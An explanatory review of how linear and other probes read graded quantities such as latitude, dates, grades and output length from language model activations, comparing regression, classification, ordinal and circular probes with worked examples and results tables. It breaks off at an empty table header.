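# Reading graded quantities from neural network activations

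## What does it mean to read a quantity from activations?

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some property of an input from a larger neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes that input. Researchers use probes to learn what information is present in a network partway through its computation. Most probes predict a category, such as whether a statement is true or whether a film review is favourable. But many properties are amounts, such as the size of a number, the latitude of a city, the release date of a song, or the chance that an answer is right. Reading a quantity from activations means predicting an amount of this kind from them.

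### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Most of the research concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text and are built on a network design called the transformer. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. A series of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, an attention step copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

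An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one token. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) probed the Llama-2 models for places and dates. Each activation held 4,096 numbers in the smallest of these models and 8,192 in the largest.

A transformer layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Most probes read the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes in information by computing weighted sums of the stream's coordinates. Rotating the whole space, and every layer's weights to match, would not change the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything alone, and a probe is trained to compute a weighted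 sum of all of them. This sum is the dot product of the activation with a fixed direction, also called a projection.

### Fitting a probe

The researcher runs the model on inputs whose true values are known, saves an activation for each (often the one at the last token), fits the probe on part of this data and tests it on the rest. The model itself stays frozen throughout. For amounts the usual choice is ridge regression, which computes its weights *w* in one step:

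*w* = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ Aᵀy

Here A is a table with one row per input and one column per activation coordinate, y lists the true values, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that the researcher sets. These weights minimise the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise much of its training data, and the penalty reduces this.

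Suppose the activation is a single number that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs whose true values are 10, 20 and 30. We subtract the mean true value, 20, to get y = −10, 0 and 10, and add it back to the predictions at the end. Then AᵀA = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and Aᵀy = 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. With no penalty, the slope is 20/2 = 10, and the probe predicts 10, 20 and 30 exactly. With a penalty of 2, the slope is 20/(2 + 2) = 5, and the probe predicts 15, 20 and 25. The penalty keeps the predictions in the same order but pulls them towards the mean.

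A classification probe, usually a logistic regression, computes the same kind of weighted sum and converts it into the probability that a given category applies.

### Scoring a probe

R² is the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions account for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a bad probe can score below 0 on new data. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures only how well the predictions rank the inputs. AUROC applies to yes-or-no labels and is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), for instance, measures how often a successful attempt at a problem scores above a failed attempt at the same problem, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

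These measures can give different results. In the worked case with the penalty, the squared errors add up to 50 against a total variation of 200, so R² is 0.75, while the rank correlation is still 1. That probe is good enough for telling which of two cities lies further north, but not for someone who needs the latitude itself.

The same R² can also mean different things on different datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, which is the R² that simple features of the input already reach, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could support. For the world's place names, short runs of letters in the name predict location with an R² of 0.61 without a language model. The useful figure is the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe closes, (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Garg's probes of scGPT, a network trained on gene activity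 in single cells, scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes closed similar shares of the gap, 57% and 52%, despite their different scores.

### Kinds of graded target

Quantities differ in ways that matter for how one sets up the probe.

- Unbounded amounts, such as the size of a number. When a dataset runs from one to a billion, the largest values dominate the squared error. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) has its probes predict the base-2 logarithm, so that every doubling counts as one step.
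- Bounded scales, such as latitude or a pain rating from 0 to 10. A weighted sum has no limits, so a ridge probe can place a town at 97 degrees north.
- Ordered levels, such as grades. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reads a four-level grade for the evidence behind medical claims. It numbers the grades 1 to 4 and computes an expected grade, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. An ordinal probe uses the order of the levels and makes no such assumption about spacing.
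- Cyclic quantities, such as the day of the week. If Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7, an ordinary regression treats two neighbouring days as the furthest apart. A common remedy is to place the days around a circle and predict the two coordinates of each point.
- Probabilities, such as the chance that a model's answer is correct. Nobody observes the chance itself, only whether each answer was right or wrong. The test is calibration: of the answers that the probe scores at 0.7, about 70% should turn out right.

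### Amount and certainty

A probe for anger returns one number per sentence. A high number might mean that the speaker is very angry, or that the sentence is very clearly about an angry speaker. These can differ, because a sentence can clearly describe slight anger ("She was mildly annoyed, and said so") or only suggest intense anger ("he may have been furious").

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose interpreting the size of a projection according to the type of property. For properties that come in degrees, such as loudness or redness, they expect the size to follow the degree. For things that don't, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they interpret the size as how strongly the input points to the thing or makes it salient. This is a sensible default, but the type of property doesn't determine what a particular probe has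 learned. Anger comes in degrees, but a probe trained only on "angry" and "not angry" labels could still learn to measure the strength of the evidence for anger rather than its degree.

Researchers often don't distinguish between detecting a concept and measuring how strongly it is present. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts in language models, rescales each detector's score to between 0 and 1 and interprets it as "how strongly a concept is present". But it checks these scores against labels that record only whether the concept is present, so a detector could pass perfectly even if its scores didn't track the concept's strength.

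In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no labels for whether a sentence from company reports and news concerned environmental, social or governance matters. They then scored artificial ten-sentence paragraphs containing a known number of relevant sentences. With activations averaged over the tokens, the rank correlation between the score and the number of relevant sentences ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 across four models and three topics. Averaging may account for much of this. A weighted sum of averaged activations equals the average of the weighted sums for each token, so even a probe that only detected whether a sentence was relevant would score a paragraph higher with each relevant sentence added. The result shows that the score tracks how much of a paragraph is on topic, but not whether it could rank single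 sentences by how relevant they are. Hazenoot and colleagues had no human-graded labels to check this.

### Lines, curves and surfaces

Suppose we vary a quantity smoothly and ignore everything else the text contributes to the activation. The network has a line code for the quantity if the activation moves along a straight line, and a curve code if its path bends. A quantity that takes two numbers to specify, such as a location on a map, can have a surface code, in which the activations spread over a flat or bent sheet. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives the general rule that if a code is continuous and gives every value a different activation, an interval of values becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop, and a rectangle becomes a sheet. Any such shape is called a representation manifold.

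### Three claims about a quantity

Papers on probing often conflate three claims: that a quantity is linearly decodable, that the network encodes it along one direction, and that the network uses the encoding.

A quantity is linearly decodable if some weighted sum of activation coordinates predicts it well on new data. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such a claim is true or false only once the model, layer, property, dataset and tolerated error are specified. For example, a linear probe that predicts the latitude of cities from layer 50 does not show that the latitude of lakes can be decoded at layer 10.

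A linear probe can recover a quantity from activations even if the network doesn't encode it along a straight line. For example, a network could encode the values 1, 2 and 3 as the points (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A probe with weights of 1 and 0 would recover the values exactly, even though the points lie on a parabola. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports something similar in real models. Linear probes could read the size of numbers in all three models tested, but the direction of greatest variation captured only 40–62% of the variation, and the code needed four or five dimensions. Gurnee and Tegmark raise a different worry about their own latitude probes. A model might have only a yes-or-no direction for each country, and the probe could compute latitude by adding these up, each weighted by its country's latitude.

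*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that even with a true line code, the direction that reads a quantity can differ from the direction that encodes it. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) to its activation for each unit of heat in a scene and (1, 1) for each unit of brightness. A scene with 3 units of heat and 2 of brightness gives (5, 2). Projecting this onto heat's own direction gives 5, which is too high because brightness also adds to the first coordinate. The weights (1, −1) cancel the brightness and give 3. But adding (1, −1) to the activation to make the scene hotter would also make it dimmer, because the result, (6, 1), encodes 5 units of heat and only 1 of brightness.

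The claim that the network uses the encoding is about what happens after the probed layer. Probing alone cannot show this, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, states. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes a common belief that linear probes find features the network uses, while complex probes may find ones it doesn't. This belief has some basis because later layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so they could extract whatever a linear probe extracts, but the probe doesn't show that any of them do.

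Evidence that a model uses the information in its activations comes from steering, which means changing an activation during a run and observing the output. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-known case, in which Anthropic researchers fixed a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. The standard should be higher for a quantity. A change corresponding to ten years should move the date in the model's answer by about ten years.

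### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularized the version in which features with values x₁, x₂, … and directions W₁, W₂, … give the activation x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. They argued that such codes suit networks because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step. According to Lee and colleagues, later writers split the idea into a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, and a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, including the circular codes for weekdays and months in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). The weak version is very hard to refute, because finding a feature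 that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it.

The values x₁ and x₂ in the formula could be amounts, but early work treated features as present or absent. One reason was that its founding examples were pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen", that differ in one attribute. Another was that its account of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, relies on most features being absent from any given input, so that they rarely interfere. That assumption suits features such as a bridge or a language, but it suits latitude poorly because every place has a latitude, and a latitude of zero means the equator, not the absence of a latitude.

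The formal theory in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also gives each concept only two values, 0 and 1. It counts a concept's code as linear if switching the concept from 0 to 1 always shifts the vector in the same direction, whatever values the other concepts take. Under that definition, the code for a single concept can't bend, because two points always lie on a line and a curve needs at least three.

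Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, later wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the paper's definition had merged two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah considered the linear behaviour more fundamental and was willing to drop the requirement of a single dimension. On that view, a representation that arranges the weekdays in a loop can still count as linear. The vector's direction represents the day, and its length can represent how strongly the text is about that day. A single projection therefore mixes two senses of amount, which value is represented and how intensely.

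Lee and colleagues trace the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" to a 1976 cognitive science paper, where it meant that people hold numbers in mind along a number line.

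## How do regression and classification probes differ on a graded target?

Regression and classification probes differ in their training labels and in their loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The labels and loss determine what a probe's score means and whether it tracks the amount across the whole scale.

### Five readouts

In the formulas below, h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and y is the true value.

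Ridge regression predicts the amount directly:

ŷ = w·h + b

A regression probe's output is in the quantity's own units, so a latitude probe returns degrees. The mean minimizes squared error, so a probe trained on squared error estimates the average true value of inputs with similar activations. The less information the activations carry about the quantity, the closer the predictions are to the overall mean.

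Logistic regression needs yes-or-no labels. The researcher chooses a cut-off c, labels each input by whether y is above it, and fits

P(y > c) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The score is the probability that the amount is above the cut-off. The weighted sum inside σ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A logistic probe can also be trained to compare two amounts. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, one logistic probe reads the activation after a prompt with two numerals and estimates the probability that the first is larger. Comparison labels don't require a numerical scale, which helps when people can say which of two texts is angrier but not by how much.

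Softmax regression extends the logistic probe to several categories. The researcher divides the scale into K bins, and each bin k gets its own weights:

P(bin k) = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)), where sₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ

The reading can be the most probable bin or the expected value, which is the average of the bins' midpoints weighted by their probabilities. *Regression as Classification* (2022), for example, uses 50 bins and takes the expected value. The full set of probabilities can also show when more than one value is likely. If a model's answer is equally likely to run to 50 or 500 tokens, a softmax probe can show two peaks, while a ridge probe predicts 275, a length that may never occur.

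Ordinal regression has one set of weights, like ridge regression, plus a threshold θₖ between each pair of neighbouring levels:

P(y ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − w·h)

Suppose a probe for four grades has thresholds at 0, 1 and 5, and an input's weighted sum is 3. The probability of grade 2 or below is σ(1 − 3) = 0.12, and that of grade 3 or below is σ(5 − 3) = 0.88. The probability of grade 3 is the difference, 0.76. Grade 2 covers one unit of the weighted sum and grade 3 covers four. The probe learns these widths from the data, which is useful for human ratings because raters may need much more evidence to move from "good" to "excellent" than from "fair" to "good".

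The simplest readout is a projection onto the difference between two class means:

w = (mean activation of high examples) − (mean activation of low examples)

The score w·h has no units and no natural zero, so it can rank inputs but not measure an amount. It also reflects any other difference between the two groups. For example, if the high examples are longer texts, the score partly measures length. Ridge and logistic probes can correct for this if the training data include enough long texts with low values and short texts with high values.

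A probe trained with squared error doesn't necessarily measure an amount, because the loss and the type of target are separate choices. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), for example, uses ridge regression to predict categories such as past tense or plural. It represents each word's category as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the right category and 0 for the others.

### Probabilities and log-odds

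Suppose a logistic probe for a scale from 0 to 10 has its cut-off at 5 and a slope of 1, so that its log-odds are y − 5. An input with a true value of 8 gets log-odds of 3 and a probability of 0.95. An input at 10 gets log-odds of 5 and a probability of 0.99. Moving from 8 to 10 therefore adds only 0.04 to the probability, while moving from 5 to 7 adds 0.38, even though the log-odds rise by 2 in both cases. This makes the log-odds the better choice for a graded reading. The choice doesn't affect AUROC or rank correlation, because the sigmoid function preserves the order of the scores.

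But log-odds aren't in the quantity's units, and their scale depends on how noisy the labels are, so large log-odds can mean a large amount or merely consistent labels. Suppose a rater marks an input as "high" when its true value plus a random error is above 5. If the error follows a logistic distribution with scale r, the correct log-odds are (y − 5)/r. The case above has r = 1. If the rater is twice as consistent, r is 0.5, and the log-odds for true values of 8 and 10 double from 3 and 5 to 6 and 10, although the amounts haven't changed. If the labels contain no errors and the probe can separate the two groups perfectly, only the penalty on the weights limits the slope.

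The example also assumes that the weighted sum rises steadily with the amount. Yes-or-no labels don't require this, because 6 and 10 get the same label. A direction that gives every value above 5 the same log-odds could fit the labels just as well.

### Levels missing from the training data

A researcher may train a probe only on clear cases, such as one-star and five-star film reviews, because their labels are more reliable. The resulting direction can fail to order the cases in between. Suppose that a network encodes how favourable a review is in one coordinate and how long it is in another, and that three-star reviews are the longest because they weigh good points against bad ones.

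| Review | Favourable | Length | Projection onto (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three stars | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Five stars | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The difference between the five-star and one-star means is (2, 2). Along this direction, one-star reviews score 2 and five-star reviews score 10, but three-star reviews score higher than both. A logistic probe with a penalty on its weights would find the same direction from these two groups. The weights (1, 0) would order all three groups correctly, but training on only the extremes doesn't favor them, because length also separates one-star from five-star reviews. Even a few three-star reviews in the test set would reveal the wrong ordering.

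Good scores on every level still don't show that the network encodes the levels in order. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted softmax probes to models that process images and text. The targets were age groups, grades of diabetic eye disease, the periods of old photographs and ratings of visual appeal. When the prompt described the scale, the rank correlation between the predicted and true levels ranged from about 0.76 to 0.94. But Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about latitude applies here too, because softmax and ridge probes could both score well if the network had an unrelated direction for each level and no ordered code.

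A harder test leaves one level out of training. If the activations encode the levels in order, a ridge probe trained on levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 should place inputs from level 3 near 3. A softmax probe can't identify level 3 because it has no weights for that level, although its expected value might still fall between 2 and 4.

### Cyclic quantities

On a cyclic scale, averaging can give absurd results. If a softmax probe for weekdays assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Monday (1) and Sunday (7), the expected value is 4, or Thursday. A circular probe avoids this by predicting a point on a circle. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, used one for the digits of a number, which are cyclic in the sense that adding 1 to a 9 gives a 0. For a digit t in base B, the target is

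(cos(2πt/B), sin(2πt/B))

The probe is a two-row matrix fitted to minimise the squared distance between its output and this point. The angle of the output in radians, multiplied by B/2π, gives the digit. For example, the digit 7 in base 10 lies at 252 degrees, at the point (−0.31, −0.95). If the probe returns (−0.2, −0.6), the angle is still about 252 degrees, so the reading is 7. Levy and Geva also tried ordinary linear probes and found them less effective.

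The angle of the output gives the value, and its length roughly indicates certainty. This is because squared error pushes the output towards the average of the possible points. If the activation determines the digit, this average lies on the circle, at length 1. If every digit is equally likely, the points cancel out and the length is 0.

### Choosing the target, the bins and the loss

A logarithmic target changes how much each error counts. If a probe predicts 1,010 for a true value of 1,000 and 11 for a true value of 1, both errors are 10 on the raw scale. On the base-2 logarithmic scale, the first error is about 0.01 and the second is 3.5. The raw scale is better for estimating a total, such as the number of tokens a server must generate, while the logarithmic scale is better when ratios matter.

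The transformation also changes what the probe predicts when an activation is compatible with more than one value. If 10 and 1,000 are equally likely, a probe trained on raw values predicts their average, 505. A probe trained on base-10 logarithms predicts the average of 1 and 3, which is 2, and this converts back to 100. Both answers are valid, so a reader needs to know which target the researcher used.

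*Improving Deep Regression with Ordinal Entropy* (2023) proves that dividing a graded target into narrower bins can make the error from replacing each value with its bin's centre arbitrarily small. But every extra bin adds a set of weights and leaves fewer examples for the others. With 1,000 training inputs, going from ten equally filled bins to 100 reduces the examples in each bin from 100 to ten. Researchers have used as few as ten bins, for a model's progress through its reasoning, and as many as 150, for character counts.

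Ordinary bins also discard distance. If the true bin is 3, the softmax loss depends only on the probability of bin 3, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to bin 4 or bin 40. Soft labels restore some of this information by giving nearby bins a share of the target. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) gives each bin a share that shrinks with its distance from the true one. It takes the expected value as its prediction and adds the squared error of that prediction to the loss. This is meant to combine classification's resistance to outliers with regression's use of distance. *Building Bridges between Regression, Clustering, and Classification* (2025) learns the soft bins instead of fixing them in advance.

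Outliers shift the best guess more under squared error than under absolute error. Suppose five similar prompts lead to answers of 100, 100, 100, 100 and 1,600 tokens. The best single guess is the mean, 400, under squared error and the median, 100, under absolute error. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes with squared error to predict how many tokens a model would generate, but scored them by absolute error. They compared the probes with always guessing the median length, the best constant guess under absolute error.

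Their study also shows how noise in the target limits a probe. The models chose words partly at random, so the same prompt could lead to answers of different lengths. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, always guessing the median length was off by 58.7 tokens on average. A probe that read only the end of the prompt was off by 42.3. To estimate the noise, Merzouk and colleagues generated ten new answers to each prompt and found that an answer differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The probe therefore closed 69% of the gap between the constant guess and this noise estimate, but only 28% of the gap between the constant guess and perfect prediction.

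### Evidence from training whole networks

Outside probing, several papers have found that networks learn continuous values better through classification. The best known is *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that estimate future rewards in reinforcement learning. Replacing squared error with a classification loss over bins greatly improved performance across many tasks, which Farebrother and colleagues attribute to richer internal representations and better handling of noisy and changing targets. *Improving Deep Regression with Ordinal Entropy* argues that squared error produces less diverse internal features than a classification loss does.

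These results are weak evidence about probes. A probe is trained on a frozen network's activations, so its loss can't make the network's representations richer. A classification loss might still help with noisy targets, but that would have to be tested on frozen activations.

Results on output length also differ from the reinforcement learning results. *OUTLETS* (2026) found that predicting the length of a model's answer directly consistently worked better than classifying it into buckets. Its method uses a draft model, a small network that guesses upcoming tokens so that the main model can check several at once. The draft model trains together with the part that predicts length, so this isn't a test of simple probes either.

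### Direct comparisons on frozen activations

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared logistic probes, ridge probes and small neural networks on activations from five open models. Kale trained each probe on 600 questions and tested it on 400 in each of three domains: factual recall, logic and mathematics. In two tasks, probes predicted whether the model's answer was correct, using activations from before the answer in one task and after it in the other. The third task had a graded target, which a logistic probe produced by estimating the chance of a correct answer from the activations after the answer. A second probe then predicted this estimate from the activations before the answer.

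The score was calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency across ten probability bands. The table averages Kale's results over the three domains, and lower scores are better.

| Target | Logistic | Ridge | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not, read before the answer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Correct or not, read after the answer | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
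| Graded confidence, read before the answer | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

In every domain, logistic regression was better calibrated than ridge on the yes-or-no targets and worse calibrated on the graded target. This supports matching the probe to the type of target, but only for calibration. A probe that gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones. Kale's comparison doesn't include a measure of ranking, so the probe with the worse calibration might rank the questions equally well. The result for graded confidence may also be partly due to how the logistic probe was set up, since standard logistic regression accepts only categories as labels. The neural networks probably did poorly because they overfit a small training set, as Kale suggests.

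Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) made the broadest comparison on ordered levels in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages. The target was the writer's level on the European CEFR scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, with C1 and C2 merged. They fitted ridge, ordinal and softmax probes, plus small neural networks for regression and classification, to text vectors from seven embedding models.

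The probes were scored with two metrics. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement and penalises an error by the square of its distance, so confusing A1 with B2 counts nine times as much as confusing A1 with A2. Macro-F1 measures how well a probe identifies each exact level and gives no credit for near misses. Both are 1 for perfect predictions. The table averages the best-layer scores for five of the seven models. It omits the other two because some of their ordinal and softmax results are identical, which may be a copying error.

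| Probe | Kappa, same collections | F1, same collections | Kappa, new collection | F1, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Ordinal | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Softmax | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Neural network, regression | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Neural network, classification | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

On essays from the same collections as the training data, the three linear probes came equally close to the right level, but the softmax probe identified the exact level more often. The neural networks showed the same difference between classification and regression. On a collection that the probes hadn't seen, the softmax probe's advantage almost disappeared. The change of collection also had a much larger effect than the choice of probe. Every kappa fell to between 0.43 and 0.46, not far above the 0.34 of a model that used only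 essay, sentence and word length.

Ridge regression did worse than the other probes on Qwen3-8B, the largest of three related models. Its average kappa across all layers was 0.53, against 0.65 for the ordinal probe and 0.68 for the softmax probe. On a smaller model of the same family, the ridge probe also did worse in the later layers, and Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the code for proficiency becomes non-linear there. But the ordinal probe also reads a single direction, so a non-linear code can't easily explain why it did so much better than the ridge probe. The ridge probe for Qwen3-8B may also have overfitted, since it had 4,097 parameters and about 4,800 training essays, and its penalty was left at the software's default. A stronger penalty might have closed the gap.

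Merzouk and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested their length probes on new data. Probes trained on natural-language tasks beat the constant guess on a different dataset in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on artificial counting tasks did so in only 2 of 28, although they were very accurate on some of their own data.

### Ordinal probes of summary quality

A further problem with human ratings is that a probe trained on them can improve just by learning how the raters use the scale. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, separated part of this effect from the information in the activations. They prompted two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, to rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The true grade was the median rating of three experts. Each model's own score was the average of the digits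 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each and rounded to a whole number.

The probes used activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its rating. Haldar and colleagues first passed each activation through a sparse autoencoder, a model that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. For each criterion, they kept the 42 to 87 features that were active disproportionately often on either good or bad summaries. They trained an ordinal probe on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320. As a control, they trained another ordinal probe on only the five digit probabilities.

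The table shows agreement with the experts as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| Model and criterion | Model's own score | Probe on digit probabilities | Probe on activation features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, coherence | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3, consistency | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3, fluency | −0.42 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
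| Gemma 3, relevance | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5, coherence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5, consistency | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3.5, fluency | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5, relevance | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The activation probes beat the models' own scores in seven of eight cases, though the margins for relevance are within sampling error. The largest gains were on fluency, and they came mostly from correcting where the scores fell on the scale. The experts' median rating for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the models usually gave lower scores. Gemma 3 matched the experts exactly on only 13% of summaries. Its unrounded scores still had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the experts' ratings, so it ordered the summaries weakly in the right direction but put them in the wrong place on the scale. Training on the digit probabilities alone raised its alpha from −0.42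 to 0.38, about four-fifths of the way to the activation probe's 0.56. Only the remaining fifth of the gain is evidence that the activations hold information about fluency that the digit probabilities lack.

The coherence results are better evidence of such information, because the control probe improved little or not at all on the models' own scores, while the activation probes reached 0.68. Simple properties of the text don't explain this, since a probe on 13 of them, such as sentence length and punctuation, reached only 0.14. For comparison, when Haldar and colleagues measured each expert's agreement with the median of the other two, the average alpha was 0.60 for coherence and 0.42 for relevance.

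Haldar and colleagues fitted only ordinal probes, so their study can't show whether ridge or softmax probes would have done as well. None of these comparisons includes a projection onto a difference of class means, a test of raw against logarithmic targets on the same activations, or a probe trained on extreme levels and scored on the middle ones.

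## Do decoded places and dates show a map and a timeline?

The best-known regression probes predict where places are and when people lived. Their high scores could mean that a language model arranges places on something like a map and events on something like a timeline, or only that it encodes coarser information, such as which country each place is in.

### The original study

Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets of names with known locations or dates. They trained ridge probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the Llama-2 activation at the last token of each name. The table shows R² on names the probes hadn't seen, using activations from 60% of the way through each model. The last column shows the results when a small neural network with 256 hidden units replaces the linear probe.

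| Dataset | Names | Linear, 7B model | Linear, 70B model | Neural network, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
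| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Neural network probes never scored more than 0.02 higher than linear probes, which is good evidence that the information is linearly decodable. Asking the model for a place's location before giving the name made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information whenever it reads the name.

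Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They used "world model" to mean a compact internal model of whatever produced the training text, rather than a huge collection of correlations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

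To test whether their probes were only adding up country memberships, Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes with one country left out. They measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to a given place's true location than that place's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the average error was 0.07 with the country in the training data and 0.16 without it. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a spatial code, because membership features for regions that cross national borders could have the same effect.

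### Does the model use the information?

Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that track location or date. Fixing one of these neurons in Llama-2-7B at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade when a famous song, film or book came out.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested more directly whether GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, uses location information. They trained a probe to predict a city's coordinates from its activation at layer 12. They then changed the activation in small steps to make the probe's prediction more or less accurate, and had the model complete a sentence with the name of the city's country. Moving the prediction towards the true coordinates raised the share of correct answers by only 0.0018, while moving it away lowered the share by 0.50, to almost zero.

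The large drop is only limited evidence that the model uses coordinates. Nothing limits how far an activation can move away from the right answer, so 80 steps may have produced activations unlike any that the model normally computes. Such activations could ruin its answers even if it doesn't use coordinates. Chen and colleagues found that random changes had no effect, but they tested this only in a separate experiment, with a country classifier they had trained on the model's last layer.

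When Chen and colleagues pushed Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the same classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the predicted country. But naming a city's country requires only information about which country it is in, so neither experiment shows that GPT-Neo uses more precise positions. The evidence for dates is better, because Modell could steer Llama-2-7B towards chosen release years for songs, films and books.

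### How much can word associations predict?

A static word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it, so "Paris" has the same vector in "Paris, Texas" as in "Paris, France". In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used static embeddings to test how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result requires a language model. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained ridge probes on these averages, using the same names and train-test split as Gurnee and Tegmark.

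Three standard sets of word vectors, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. The signal comes from many words that don't state a location. For example, place names further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while place names further west have vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue".

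Llama-2-7B still did much better, with R² of 0.88 and 0.78 on the same names. The larger size of its activations doesn't explain the gap, because R² fell by only about 0.02 when Barenholtz compressed them to 300 numbers, the size of the static vectors.

Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names, because two places with the same name get the same average of word vectors. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the article's links with other articles. The table compares the methods on the test names that have such a vector.

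| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
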